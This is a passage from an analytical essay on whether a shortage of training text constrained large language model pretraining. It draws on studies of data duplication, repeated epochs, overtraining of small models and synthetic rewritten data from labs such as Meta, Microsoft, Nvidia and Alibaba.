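A more basic objection to extrapolating from these experiments is that they used at most billions of unique tokens, from datasets that researchers had cleaned of most duplicates. A collection of 15T tokens may already contain the same information many times in different words, so the first pass through it would be more like a second or third.

Kazdan, Levi and colleagues argue in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) that this problem grows with scale. They took 1,000 educational web pages, translated them or changed their spelling and capitalisation, and measured each version's gradient, the direction in which it pushes the model's parameters during training. In weak models, the gradients of a page and its translation were often no more similar than those of two unrelated English pages. In stronger models, a page and its translation had consistently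 closer gradients. Training a capable model on a translation therefore partly repeats training on the original.

They also represented about 190 million web pages as points, with pages of similar meaning close together. As they added pages, the distance from each page to its nearest neighbour shrank at a steady rate up to about 10 million pages, then much faster. In a dataset written entirely by a model, the faster shrinking began at about a tenth of that size. Larger models thus train on datasets with more near-repeats, which they are also better at recognising.

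The third part of their study is weaker evidence about frontier runs. Kazdan and colleagues could not train models large enough to recognise repeated meaning, so they used exact copies, which they describe as a worst case. They drew training text at random from pools of 100,000 to 100 million pages, and repetition hurt the larger models more. The pools stayed the same size as the models grew, so z rose with model size, and larger models would be expected to do worse. The result doesn't show that a model trained on proportionally more text would have the same problem.

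Repetition within a dataset could add to the loss. FineWeb's 15T tokens already contain the average passage about four times, so three passes would show a model that passage 12 times. By the effective-data formula, those 45T tokens are worth about 33T tokens of distinct text, compared with 43T if FineWeb had no internal repetition. For a dense run of 3×10^26 FLOP, training on them instead of 45T distinct tokens is like losing a little under a quarter of the compute.

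However, another 30T tokens from the same kind of web pages would also contain repeated passages. By the same formula, 45T tokens in which each passage appears four times count as only about 42T. Hidden repetition therefore lowers the value of new text as well as old text, so training on the same text several times loses less than it first appears to. Meta had also removed near-duplicates across the whole Llama 3 dataset, so its 15T tokens should have contained fewer copies than FineWeb, although its method would not have caught translations or articles that make the same points in other words.

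### Who repeated text in large runs

Several developers have repeated text at the scale of trillions of tokens, but none of them published a clean comparison with fresh text.

The Allen Institute for AI trained the three main sizes of OLMo 2 on the same mix, which contains about 3.9T tokens according to *Train Once, Answer All* (2025). *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the 7-billion-parameter model went through the mix once, the 13-billion model processed 5T tokens, and the 32-billion model processed 6.06T. The largest model therefore made about one and a half passes. Nvidia trained a 15-billion-parameter model on all 8T tokens of its dataset, then briefly continued training it on text it had mostly seen before, with more weight on the better sources, according to the *Nemotron-4 15B Technical Report* (2024).

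Microsoft went much further with Phi-4, a model of 14 billion parameters that processed about 10T tokens. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, list the number of passes for each kind of text:

| Text | Unique tokens | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 1.3T | 1.2 |
| Code | 0.82T | 2.4 |
| Books, papers and other acquired text | 0.58T | 1.7 |
| Web pages rewritten by a model | 0.29T | 5.2 |
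| Other synthetic text | 0.29T | 13.8 |

The model trained on about 3.3T unique tokens in total, three times each on average. Abdin and colleagues had compared 4 and 12 passes through a fixed set of synthetic text, filling the rest of the training run with new web pages. The models that made 12 passes scored higher on MMLU despite training on fewer unique tokens, and the researchers saw no overfitting. They had also trained a 13-billion-parameter model entirely on synthetic text, with more than 20 passes through each source, and its benchmark scores kept improving.

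Microsoft repeated this text because it was better than new web pages for the skills it wanted, so the repetition isn't evidence that it had run out of new text. The experiment is also weak evidence about much larger models. Phi-4 processed about 700 tokens per parameter, and a model that small relative to its dataset can tolerate many passes. A trillion-parameter model trained on 40 tokens per parameter can tolerate far fewer.

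The only specific evidence that leading closed labs repeat text is the leak about GPT-4's two passes through ordinary text and four through code. Code may be a poor choice for so many passes. When Chai and Xiong trained small models on seven kinds of text separately, heavy repetition did the most harm with code and the least with books. Showing a model the same section of text several times in a row was also far worse than going through the whole dataset before starting again.

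If the leak is accurate, OpenAI considered repeating text acceptable in 2022, at the scale of 13T tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues published their four-epoch result in 2023, more than a year before Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. Meta still trained that model on its text about once, at almost exactly the ratio of tokens to parameters that it considered best. If Meta had wanted a run several times larger and had lacked only the text, a second and third pass would have been an obvious thing to try.

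## What do small models trained on trillions of tokens show?

Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on about the same 15T tokens as the largest, with 405 billion. That is nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, far above the 20 to 40 that give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. This doesn't by itself show that Meta had text to spare, because it could train both models on the same text.

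### Thousands of tokens per parameter

This overtraining grew quickly. Meta trained its 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 model on 1T tokens and the Llama 2 model of the same size on 2T, according to *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024). The *Qwen3 Technical Report* states that Alibaba trained every Qwen3 model on the full 36T tokens, including one with only 0.6 billion parameters.

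| Model | Developer | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Tokens needed at 40 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | Meta | 1T | 140 | 0.28T |
| Llama 2 7B | Meta | 2T | 290 | 0.28T |
| Llama 3 8B | Meta | 15T | 1,900 | 0.32T |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Alibaba | 12T | 24,000 | 0.02T |
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 36T | 4,500 | 0.32T |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Alibaba | 36T | 60,000 | 0.02T |
| Gemma 3 4B | Google | 4T | 1,000 | 0.16T |
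| Gemma 3 12B | Google | 12T | 1,000 | 0.48T |

Google trained the smaller of two Gemma 3 models on 4T tokens and the larger on 12T, about 1,000 tokens per parameter for each, according to *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025). Google evidently had at least 12T tokens available, so a small model's token count can be well below the size of the developer's collection.

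### Why developers overtrain

The compute-optimal ratio ignores the cost of using the model after training, which Sardana and colleagues added. A model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each training token, but only about 2 for each token it reads or writes in use, because it no longer has to work out how to change its parameters. The total over its lifetime is:

6 × N × D + 2 × N × U

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and U the number of tokens the model processes for its users. Sardana and colleagues chose a target loss and used the Chinchilla formula to find the N and D that would reach it while minimizing this total. A smaller model needs more training tokens to reach the same loss, but it uses less compute for each token it processes for users.

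In one of their cases, users send and receive 5T tokens over the model's lifetime.

| | Lowest training cost | Lowest total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 30 billion | 16.4 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.56T | 3.27T |
| Tokens per parameter | 52 | 200 |
| FLOP for training | 2.8×10^23 | 3.2×10^23 |
| FLOP for use | 3.0×10^23 | 1.6×10^23 |
| Total FLOP | 5.8×10^23 | 4.9×10^23 |

The smaller model takes 15 per cent more computation to train and 45 per cent less to run, which saves 16 per cent overall. The ratio of tokens to parameters starts at 52 instead of 20 because Sardana and colleagues used the original Chinchilla constants. With the corrected constants, a developer who would otherwise train a 30-billion-parameter model on about 20 tokens per parameter should train one with about 14 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens, which would save about 30 per cent.

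The saving is larger in dollars. A model writes its answers one token at a time, and Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips doing this reach only 1 per cent of their top speed, against 50 per cent in training. Under these assumptions, the cheapest model for the same loss and the same 5T tokens of use had 8.6 billion parameters and was trained on 12.1T tokens. It cut the total cost from $10.8 million to $4.5 million. Its ratio of 1,400 tokens per parameter is not far from Llama 3 8B's.

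These savings depend on the formula holding at ratios far outside the data it was fitted to. To check, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with up to 6 billion parameters on between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text. Loss kept falling up to 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model, and up to 1,000 for the larger models they trained that far. But it fell more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary ratios predicts, so the 12.1T model would probably be somewhat worse than the one it is supposed to match.

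Some models also have to be small to fit on the devices that run them. Yang and colleagues built the two smallest Qwen2 models for phones, earphones and smart glasses. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) adds that compute budgets are often flexible, because a developer can let a small model train for longer. It notes that the Chinchilla rule would have suggested training a 70-billion-parameter model on 2T tokens in place of Llama 3 8B. That run would have taken about the same computation as Llama 3 8B's, with less than a seventh of the text.

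### Does overtraining prove that text was plentiful?

Text can be reused after training, but the argument from small models depends on its being used up. After training the 8-billion-parameter model on 15T tokens, Meta still had all 15T for the next one. The training took about 7×10^23 FLOP, or 2 per cent of the computation for the 405-billion-parameter model. A lab that desperately wanted more text for its largest model would still have good reason to train its smallest on all the text it had.

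Sardana and colleagues assumed that developers had plenty of text and too few chips, so their calculation isn't evidence that this was true.

An overtrained model shows that its developer already had enough text for a much larger run. At 40 tokens per parameter, Meta could have done a run about 47 times the size of Llama 3 8B's on the same text, and Alibaba could have done one 1,500 times the size of Qwen3-0.6B's. The table gives the limits for several ratios, using the formula C = 6D²/r.

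| Best tokens per active parameter | Largest run on 15T tokens | Largest run on 36T tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (dense) | 6.8×10^25 FLOP, 3 times GPT-4 | 3.9×10^26 FLOP, 19 times GPT-4 |
| 40 (dense) | 3.4×10^25 FLOP, 1.6 times GPT-4 | 1.9×10^26 FLOP, 9 times GPT-4 |
| 120 (sparse) | 1.1×10^25 FLOP, half of GPT-4 | 6.5×10^25 FLOP, 3 times GPT-4 |
| 240 (sparse) | 5.6×10^24 FLOP, a quarter of GPT-4 | 3.2×10^25 FLOP, 1.5 times GPT-4 |

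Alibaba's largest Qwen3 run trained the dense 32-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens and took about 6.9×10^24 FLOP. Alibaba had enough text for a dense run about 28 times that size at 40 tokens per parameter, or a sparse run 5 to 9 times that size. Some of the 36 trillion tokens may be repeated documents, but even if only 30 trillion were distinct, the largest dense run at that ratio would still be 1.4×10^26 FLOP. Trillions of the tokens were synthetic, so this is evidence of how much text Alibaba had, not of how much people had written.

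By contrast, Meta's largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, had already reached the size that its dataset could support, although the 8-billion-parameter model makes text look abundant. At 40 tokens per parameter, 15T tokens support a run of 3.4×10^25 FLOP, and the largest model's run took 3.8×10^25.

Small models can even lead to overestimates of how much good text was available. Yang and colleagues trained the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on a loosely filtered 12T-token dataset and the other dense models on a more strictly filtered 7T-token one. Training the smallest model took only about 1 per cent of the computation of the 72-billion-parameter run, so Alibaba could be less selective about its data. An estimate of Alibaba's supply based on the smallest model would include 5T tokens that the company preferred not to use for its best model.

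Overtraining also increases the demand for text. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 60T tokens at 210 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 26T at a ratio of 40. A lab with less than 60T could still do the run by training a larger model, but it would lack the text to get the same quality from a smaller model that costs less to run.

### One dataset for three sizes of Llama 3

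Meta trained its models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on about the same text. This would be expected if Meta had run out of text and trained every model on all of it, but also if it had first decided how large its biggest model should be, collected enough text for that model, and reused it for the smaller ones.

Some people at the time saw Llama 3 in the first way. The Interconnects newsletter article *Llama 3* concluded that developers should now train on all the data they have or fall behind. It quoted Meta's announcement that, after 15T tokens, the two smaller models were still improving by about the same amount with each doubling of training data. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, took this to mean that most models were undertrained by a factor of perhaps 100 to 1,000, according to The Decoder's *Current LLMs "undertrained by a factor of maybe 100-1000X or more"*. For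 Llama 3 8B, even the lower factor would mean 1,500T tokens, about three times the estimated size of the indexed web.

By that standard, every lab will always be short of text for its small models, even if it would not have trained them for longer with more text. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, going from 15T to 30T tokens would double the computation and lower the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model by only 0.35 per cent. Meta could also have had most of that gain from a second pass through the same 15T tokens, because at nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, repeated text would have been almost as good as new text. Meta stopped after about one pass, so text probably did not limit even the small run.

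For the largest model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* mostly supports the second reading. Meta's scaling experiments started from a budget of 3.8×10^25 FLOP, and the recommended number of tokens depended only on that budget, so having another 20T tokens would not have changed the recommendation. Meta trained on 39 tokens per parameter, close to the recommended 41, whereas a lab that ran out of text before compute should have fallen clearly short.

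After sorting its web pages by subject, Meta also left out some usable pages from categories that are overrepresented on the web, such as arts and entertainment. A lab with too few tokens of any kind would have kept them.

The hardware figures support the same conclusion. Meta trained the model on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. At about 4×10^14 FLOP per second per chip, the training would take about 67 days without interruption. Using twice as much text at the same ratio of text to parameters would have taken four times the computation, or about nine months on those chips.

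Meta does not explain how it chose its budget of 3.8×10^25 FLOP, which weakens this reading. If its planners already knew that they would have about 15T good tokens, they may have chosen a budget to match, and the scaling experiments would then have confirmed a decision that Meta had partly based on the supply of text. The dataset and model would fit closely whether the budget or the token count came first, so the fit does not settle the question. Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on 40T tokens a year later, which makes a hard limit at 15T less likely, but Scout's count includes images.

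### How far overtraining can go

Doubling a small model's training text improves it much less than making it larger does. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model performed about as well as the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which had trained on half as many tokens. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, going from 18 trillion to 36 trillion tokens closes only about a fifth of the gap in loss between 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models, so most of the improvement probably came from better text or a better training method.

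Overtraining may also harm fine-tuning, in which developers train a pretrained model further on a much smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, taken from different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the copies that had seen more text were always better. Afterwards, the copy pretrained on 3T tokens scored up to 3 per cent lower than the 2.3T copy on a test of following instructions, and about 2 per cent lower on several general benchmarks. It performed at the level of a copy pretrained on 1.5T.

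Springer and colleagues' explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model's parameters more fragile. They trained small models on different numbers of tokens, then added the same amount of random noise to each model's parameters. The models trained on more tokens lost more of their ability to predict text. Eventually this loss outweighs the benefit of the extra pretraining.

Two later studies attribute much of the problem to the learning rate, which sets how far training moves the parameters at each step. Developers usually lower it towards the end of pretraining to reduce the loss. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) measured how strongly random changes to the parameters altered a model's predictions. In two models whose developers had kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining, this sensitivity stayed flat until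 they lowered it, then rose sharply. In one of the models, SmolLM3, forgetting during fine-tuning jumped at the same point. The researchers recommend fine-tuning with the lowest learning rate that still works. They acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and does not prove cause and effect.

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the remedy directly by pretraining models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters without lowering the learning rate. The models' loss after pretraining was worse, by 0.07 and 0.13 respectively. After fine-tuning, they scored higher on average than the best models with a falling rate, by a slight 0.3 points for the smaller model and 1.1 points for the larger. The advantage also appeared in a longer run of 2T tokens.

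The number of tokens probably still matters. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in every run of their own small models, and the models trained on more tokens were still more fragile.

These results don't bear on the largest runs. OLMo-1B showed harm at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, while a 7-billion-parameter version showed none at 3T tokens, or about 430 per parameter. Llama 3 405B was trained on only 39 tokens per parameter. If overtraining does harm small models, their developers have a reason to train them on less text, which would make the supply of text less of a constraint.

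## Did labs turn to synthetic data because text had run short?

Alibaba reached 36T tokens for Qwen3 partly by having its own models write trillions of them. A lab might do this because it had run out of human writing, or because a model could write better training text than most of the web, even if the lab still had plenty of human writing. The use of synthetic text is therefore weak evidence of a shortage. Stronger evidence would come from knowing which text developers rewrote, why they rewrote it, and whether synthetic text still improves a model when fresh text is available.

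### How developers make synthetic text

The simplest method is to rewrite existing pages. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) split pages from the web dataset C4 into passages of at most 300 tokens, because the rewriting model often lost information in longer ones. They asked Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to paraphrase each passage in a set style, such as that of Wikipedia or a series of questions and answers. They then trained new models on equal amounts of original and rewritten text. Rewritten text is unusually clean, so they kept the originals to help the models cope with typos and messy pages.

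The rewriter is supposed to change only the form. The prompt in *RePro* (2025), a later version of the method, requires it to keep the meaning, structure and approximate length of the page and add no ideas. Small models often fail at this. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) had a model with about a billion parameters turn web pages into questions, answers and similar exercises. A second model judged only 35 per cent of the results faithful to the page. After they trained the rewriter with rewards for faithfulness, 96 per cent passed. That probably overstates the improvement, because the judge also supplied the rewards, but scores on a separate check of whether names in the text came from the page improved too.

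For its Phi models, Microsoft instead had models write new teaching material. For phi-1.5, its researchers chose 20,000 topics and generated roughly 20 billion tokens of textbook-like passages on science, daily life and common sense, according to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023). Phi-4 relied more on existing text. Abdin and colleagues selected educational web pages, books and code, split them into passages, and scored each passage for its facts and reasoning. A model turned the best passages into exercises, discussions and worked reasoning, then criticised and revised its own drafts.

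They also collected questions from websites and forums and had a model answer each one several times. They discarded a question as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or too vague if the answers had nothing in common. For programming, they gave a model existing code and had it write an instruction that would lead to that code. They kept the pair only if the model could reproduce nearly the same code from the instruction.

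For Qwen3, Alibaba used its earlier Qwen2.5 models, including versions specialised in mathematics and in code, to generate textbooks, questions with answers, and code snippets.

### How much they used

Nvidia has published the most detailed breakdown. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) sorted English Common Crawl pages by quality and used a 12-billion-parameter model to rewrite the worst and best pages. They turned 403 billion tokens of the worst pages into 336 billion tokens in the style of Wikipedia. They turned 451 billion tokens of the best pages into about 1.5 trillion tokens by rewriting each page in five ways.

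| Model or dataset | Developer | Released | Synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | Microsoft | September 2023 | about 0.02T, nearly 80 per cent of the dataset |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | December 2024 | 0.58T, repeated until it made up 55 per cent of training |
| Nemotron-CC | Nvidia | December 2024 | 1.9T of 6.3T, or 30 per cent |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | trillions of tokens out of 36T |
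| Nemotron 3 Nano | Nvidia | December 2025 | 2.1T of newly rewritten pages, added to earlier ones |

The Phi-4 figure excludes the code in its training data, some of which was also synthetic. Microsoft reused Phi-4's synthetic text in the 5-trillion-token dataset for a smaller model, according to the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025).

Other developers have disclosed less. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, names Kimi K2, Qwen2.5, Grok and GPT-5 as models whose developers reported heavy use of rewritten text or clear gains from it. DatologyAI sells this kind of data preparation, so it benefits if the method looks popular. Meta does not state whether Llama 3's pretraining text included rewritten text. DeepSeek did not deliberately add any to V3's, so a lab could assemble about 15T tokens in 2024 without depending on rewritten pages.

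### Rewritten, repeated or fresh text

If developers used synthetic text only to make up for missing pages, it should be compared with repeating the pages they had. Comparing it with more fresh text helps show whether supply was the problem. The table gives benchmark scores from four studies, where higher is better. Each study used its own tests, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Parameters | Tokens in training | Limited text, repeated | Same text plus synthetic | More original text |
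|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 300 billion | 47.4 | 49.4 | 47.3 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 1 billion | 29 billion | 28.9 | 29.9 | 29.4 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 3 billion | 56 billion | 36.2 | 37.5 | 36.9 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 7 billion | 138 billion | 42.0 | 44.5 | 42.5 |
| Su and colleagues | 8 billion | 1T | 55.8 | 56.7 | not tested |
| Yu and Xiong | 2 billion | 70 billion | 54.5 | 58.6 | 57.8 |

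The cleanest comparison is in *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025). They took a pool of web pages, kept the best tenth, and trained on it for four passes. In a second run, they replaced half of those tokens with rewritten text. In a third, they started from a pool twice as large, so that each page appeared only twice. At 7 billion parameters, doubling the web text raised the score by half a point, while adding rewritten text raised it by 2.5 points. At 3 billion parameters, equal parts of original and rewritten text scored 36.4, below the run with twice as much web text. The score rose to 37.5 only when the rewritten share fell to 40 per cent.

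Maini and colleagues found much the same. Training on half of C4 for about three and a half passes gave the same average score as training on all of it for about two. Repeating the same pages a few times did little harm, so a shortage of text was not holding these models back. Rewriting still helped them, so most of its benefit must have come from improving the quality of the text.

In Nvidia's test, Su and colleagues started with a mix in which the best pages appeared eight times, then replaced four of the eight copies with synthetic versions. The shortage was more serious here, but the gain was still under one point.

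Yu and Xiong tested a much harsher shortage. Their 2-billion-parameter model had only 4 billion tokens of distinct text, a tenth of what the Chinchilla rule recommends. When they repeated that text, the model stopped improving after 52 billion tokens, so they ended the run early. The run that mixed original and synthetic text lasted 70 billion tokens, so the fair comparison is with a model trained on 70 billion tokens of entirely new text. The model trained on the mix did slightly better on average, but worse on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can tell how everyday passages continue. No leading lab faced a shortage this severe in 2024. A lab with 15 trillion tokens had more than half of what a dense run of 10^26 FLOP needed.

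Some of the benefit may come from knowledge the rewriting model gained in its own training. Nguyen and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which had learned from far more text than the models they were training. Rewritten text raised their 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 32.6 to 44.7, which is hard to explain by better wording alone. In Maini and colleagues' experiments, the biggest improvement was on a test of common misconceptions, and they suggest that the rewriting model corrected errors as it paraphrased.

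Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) removed most of this advantage in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. They pretrained a model on 5 billion tokens, taught it to rewrite using only 1,000 example documents from a stronger model, and had it rewrite its own training text. They then trained a new model of the same size on the original and rewritten text. Rewriting let the new model learn more from the same pages. At every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, the new model reached a lower loss than the best model trained on repeated text alone, even after they counted the computation spent on rewriting.

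The benefit of rewriting depended on how scarce the text was. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best share of rewritten text was 13 per cent when the compute budget allowed three passes over the original text, and 71 per cent when it allowed 24. On question answering, repeating the original text worked better for budgets of up to six passes. A lab that trained on 15T tokens three times in a dense run of 3×10^26 FLOP would have about 14 distinct tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two in this experiment. Its shortage would be much milder, so it would have even less reason to replace repeated text with rewritten text.

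### What a lab with plenty of text would do

Roberts and colleagues also studied the opposite case, in which natural text was unlimited and only computation was limited. Each rewritten token takes extra computation, about 4 FLOP per rewriter parameter, because the rewriter has to read the original and write the new version. Even so, the best share of synthetic text rose from under 10 per cent at 3×10^18 FLOP to 32 per cent at 10^22, which means synthetic text was more than a substitute for missing natural text. For mathematics and code, the best choice was to train entirely on rewritten text, even with budgets far below 10^22 FLOP.

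They checked the prediction by training a 22-billion-parameter model with 10^22 FLOP. With 32 per cent rewritten text, its average loss on 16 kinds of text was 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for natural text alone. Loss fell by far the most on computer code, from 1.106 to 0.694, and it also fell noticeably on forums and social media. The gain on Wikipedia was about 1 per cent, and on English pages from C4 the two models were practically equal, at 0.828 and 0.827. The natural text was FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages that contains little code, whereas the rewriter had trained on a good deal of code. A lab that already had code in its mix would gain less, and its best share of rewritten text might be lower.

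Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, reached a similar figure with a different method. At Meta, they trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on mixtures of Common Crawl pages and synthetic text, and compared models trained on the same number of tokens. Mixtures with about 30 per cent rewritten text worked best. Rewritten text alone was no better than the original pages, and textbook-style text alone was much worse. Their web pages were unfiltered, so a good filter could probably have produced part of the gain.

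By these measures, the shares of synthetic text in Nemotron-CC and Phi-4 do not imply a shortage. Nemotron-CC's 30 per cent is about what a developer with unlimited web pages might choose. Phi-4's 55 per cent is higher, but Microsoft wanted a model that was good at mathematics, science and code, where the best share is also higher.

### What developers wanted from it

Microsoft's motive is the clearest. The whole phi-1.5 dataset came to under 30 billion tokens at a time when Meta was training on 2 trillion, so Microsoft could have filled it with human writing. The Phi-4 Technical Report argues that synthetic text is easier to learn from than human writing, not a "cheap substitute" for it. A person may write down the answer to a mathematics problem first and the reasoning afterwards, but a model that predicts one token at a time can't produce the answer before it has worked through the steps.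 Text written by a model puts the steps in a learnable order. It also resembles the conversations in which people will later use the model. Microsoft could have used more new web pages for Phi-4, but had found extra passes over synthetic text more useful.

Nvidia used synthetic data both to improve poor text and to get more good text. Su and colleagues rewrote the worst pages to remove noise and errors, and the best pages to get more unique tokens, citing the finding that repetition becomes less useful after about four passes. By that account, about four fifths of Nvidia's synthetic tokens were meant to add to its supply of good text. A year later, Nvidia extended the method to the second-best group of pages, again to get more unique high-quality tokens, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025).

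But Nvidia ran short of its best pages because it wanted to train a small, cheap model for a very long time. To test the dataset, Su and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15T tokens, the same amount as Llama 3.1 8B, and it scored slightly better on average than Meta's model. That run took about 7×10^23 FLOP. A larger model trained with the same compute at 40 tokens per parameter would need only about 2.2T tokens, and Nvidia had 4.4T tokens of deduplicated human text from English Common Crawl alone.

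The same is true of Alibaba, which had enough text for a dense run about 28 times the size of its largest Qwen3 run. Trillions of synthetic tokens helped it overtrain its models and improve them at mathematics and code, but it could have done runs of the same size without those tokens.

Rewriting a page can both improve its text and add to the usable supply. Nguyen and colleagues ran their rewriter over pages of middling quality and kept the best tenth of the output. About 82 per cent of the rewritten text they used came from pages that their filter would otherwise have discarded. For a lab that filters out 90 per cent or more of the web, improving bad pages has nearly the same effect as finding more good ones.

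Researchers have increasingly presented synthetic text as an answer to scarcity. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to get past a "data wall", and *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) introduces a dataset of 486 billion rewritten tokens as a response to the limits of what crawlers can collect. These statements are better evidence that researchers expected a shortage than that one had already held anyone back. Nguyen and colleagues had to create a shortage for their experiments by using only a small sample of Common Crawl.

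### Could synthetic text have filled a larger run?

The computing needed to generate the text would not have been a serious obstacle for a large lab. Maini and colleagues produced about 3 million tokens an hour on one Nvidia A100 chip. At that speed, 10T rewritten tokens would take about 3.3 million chip-hours, or roughly 6 per cent of the chip time that GPT-4's pretraining reportedly used. A lab can also spread the work over any idle chips, because each passage can be rewritten separately. The computing needed for rewriting matters more for small models. Maini and colleagues spent about 25,000 chip-hours on rewriting and estimated that training one of their 1.3-billion-parameter models took about 6,000.

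A lab also doesn't need its best model to rewrite text. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model produced better rewrites than a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further improvement.

A more serious limit is that rewriting adds few new facts. The 13-billion-parameter model that Abdin and colleagues trained only on synthetic text scored 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, than an earlier Phi model that was also trained on web pages. The gap was 7.7 points when direct rewrites of web pages made up half of the mix. A lab that lacked text on some subject could not have made up for it by rewriting pages on other subjects. *BeyondWeb* also found that having a model continue existing web pages was little better than repeating them.

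Some researchers have warned of a worse outcome, model collapse. In the best-known demonstration, by Shumailov and colleagues in 2024, each model learned from text generated by the previous one. According to Yu and Xiong's summary, the rarer kinds of text disappeared over successive rounds. The usual reply is that this happens when synthetic text replaces human text, and that developers can avoid it by adding synthetic text to their human text, as the large developers in the table did.

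Kang and colleagues tested a single round of training on synthetic text, not several generations of models. They estimated the loss that a model would approach with unlimited parameters and tokens, and it was lower for every mixture of web pages and synthetic text than for web pages alone. This contradicts an earlier result in which as little as 1 per cent of synthetic text harmed a small model trained on simple stories. Kang and colleagues did see signs of collapse with textbook-style text, which a model writes largely from its own knowledge.

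How well any of this works at the scale of GPT-4 is uncertain. When Kang and colleagues extrapolated their results to larger models, synthetic text became less useful and the models tolerated a smaller share of it. Roberts and colleagues' 22-billion-parameter model still benefited, but a dense model trained with 10^26 FLOP would be about 30 times larger. OpenAI and Google were disappointed by their early results with synthetic text in pretraining, according to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a summary of press reports from late 2024.

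A lab planning a large run in 2023 had even less evidence about synthetic data. The published examples were datasets of a few tens of billions of tokens for models with about a billion parameters, and Nvidia did not release its 1.9T synthetic tokens until December 2024. For a lab short of text, repeating the text it had would have been safer than using synthetic data.

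## Was good text scarce even if text was not?

Rewriting adds few new facts, so a lab that wants to train its model on more facts has to find new sources. The indexed web held roughly 100T tokens of usable text in 2024, far more than any lab had trained on, but most of it was ordinary web pages. Someone who thinks data limited pretraining can accept this estimate and still argue that labs had already used the most valuable text to train GPT-4 and its rivals.

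### Why the best text goes first

A lab building a training set starts with the text it trusts most, such as books, scientific papers, encyclopaedias and good code. It then adds web pages, best first, so each new batch is worse than the average of what it already has. By the square-root rule, a run with ten times the FLOP needs about 3.2 times as much text. If the lab repeats nothing, more than two thirds of the tokens in the larger run come from text it passed over for the smaller one.

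In the DCLM experiments, Li and colleagues doubled the share of web pages that passed their filter, and their model lost five points on MMLU. This gives some idea of how fast text quality falls as a filter admits more pages.

The New York Times reported in *How Tech Giants Cut Corners to Harvest Data for A.I.* (2024) that OpenAI had used up the reputable English text on the internet by late 2021. The essay *AI scaling myths* also cites signs that developers had already reached the limit of high-quality text. But the shortage did not stop OpenAI from going on to train GPT-4, which took about 70 times as much computation as GPT-3.

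Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, has made the fullest case that good text was scarce. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he notes that the indexed web holds about 30 times as many tokens as a GPT-4-level run uses, but argues that a lack of high-quality tokens still limits performance. His evidence is an internal Meta document from Kadrey v. Meta, a copyright case brought by book authors. In it, Meta's Llama 3 team called LibGen, a pirate library of books and papers, "essential to meet SOTA numbers", meaning state-of-the-art scores. According to the document, OpenAI and Mistral also used LibGen, but that claim rests only on word of mouth.

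Ord's figure of 30 counts the web before filtering. If we count only the 100T usable tokens, the labs had about seven times as much text as they were using, so his point about quality is somewhat stronger than he made it.

### Ord and Nesov on the value of scaling

In October 2025, Ord wrote in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that the growth of pretraining had "stalled out". A commenter objected, citing Vladimir Nesov's argument that the scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as compute grows, still held.

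Ord replied that he disagreed with Nesov less than it seemed. He accepted that the scaling laws might hold without even a kink in the curve. But he thought that labs were increasing pretraining compute less than threefold a year, down from more than tenfold. He also thought that each tenfold increase brought fewer practical benefits, possibly because labs had already trained on all the books, "leaving only marginal gains in Reddit comments".

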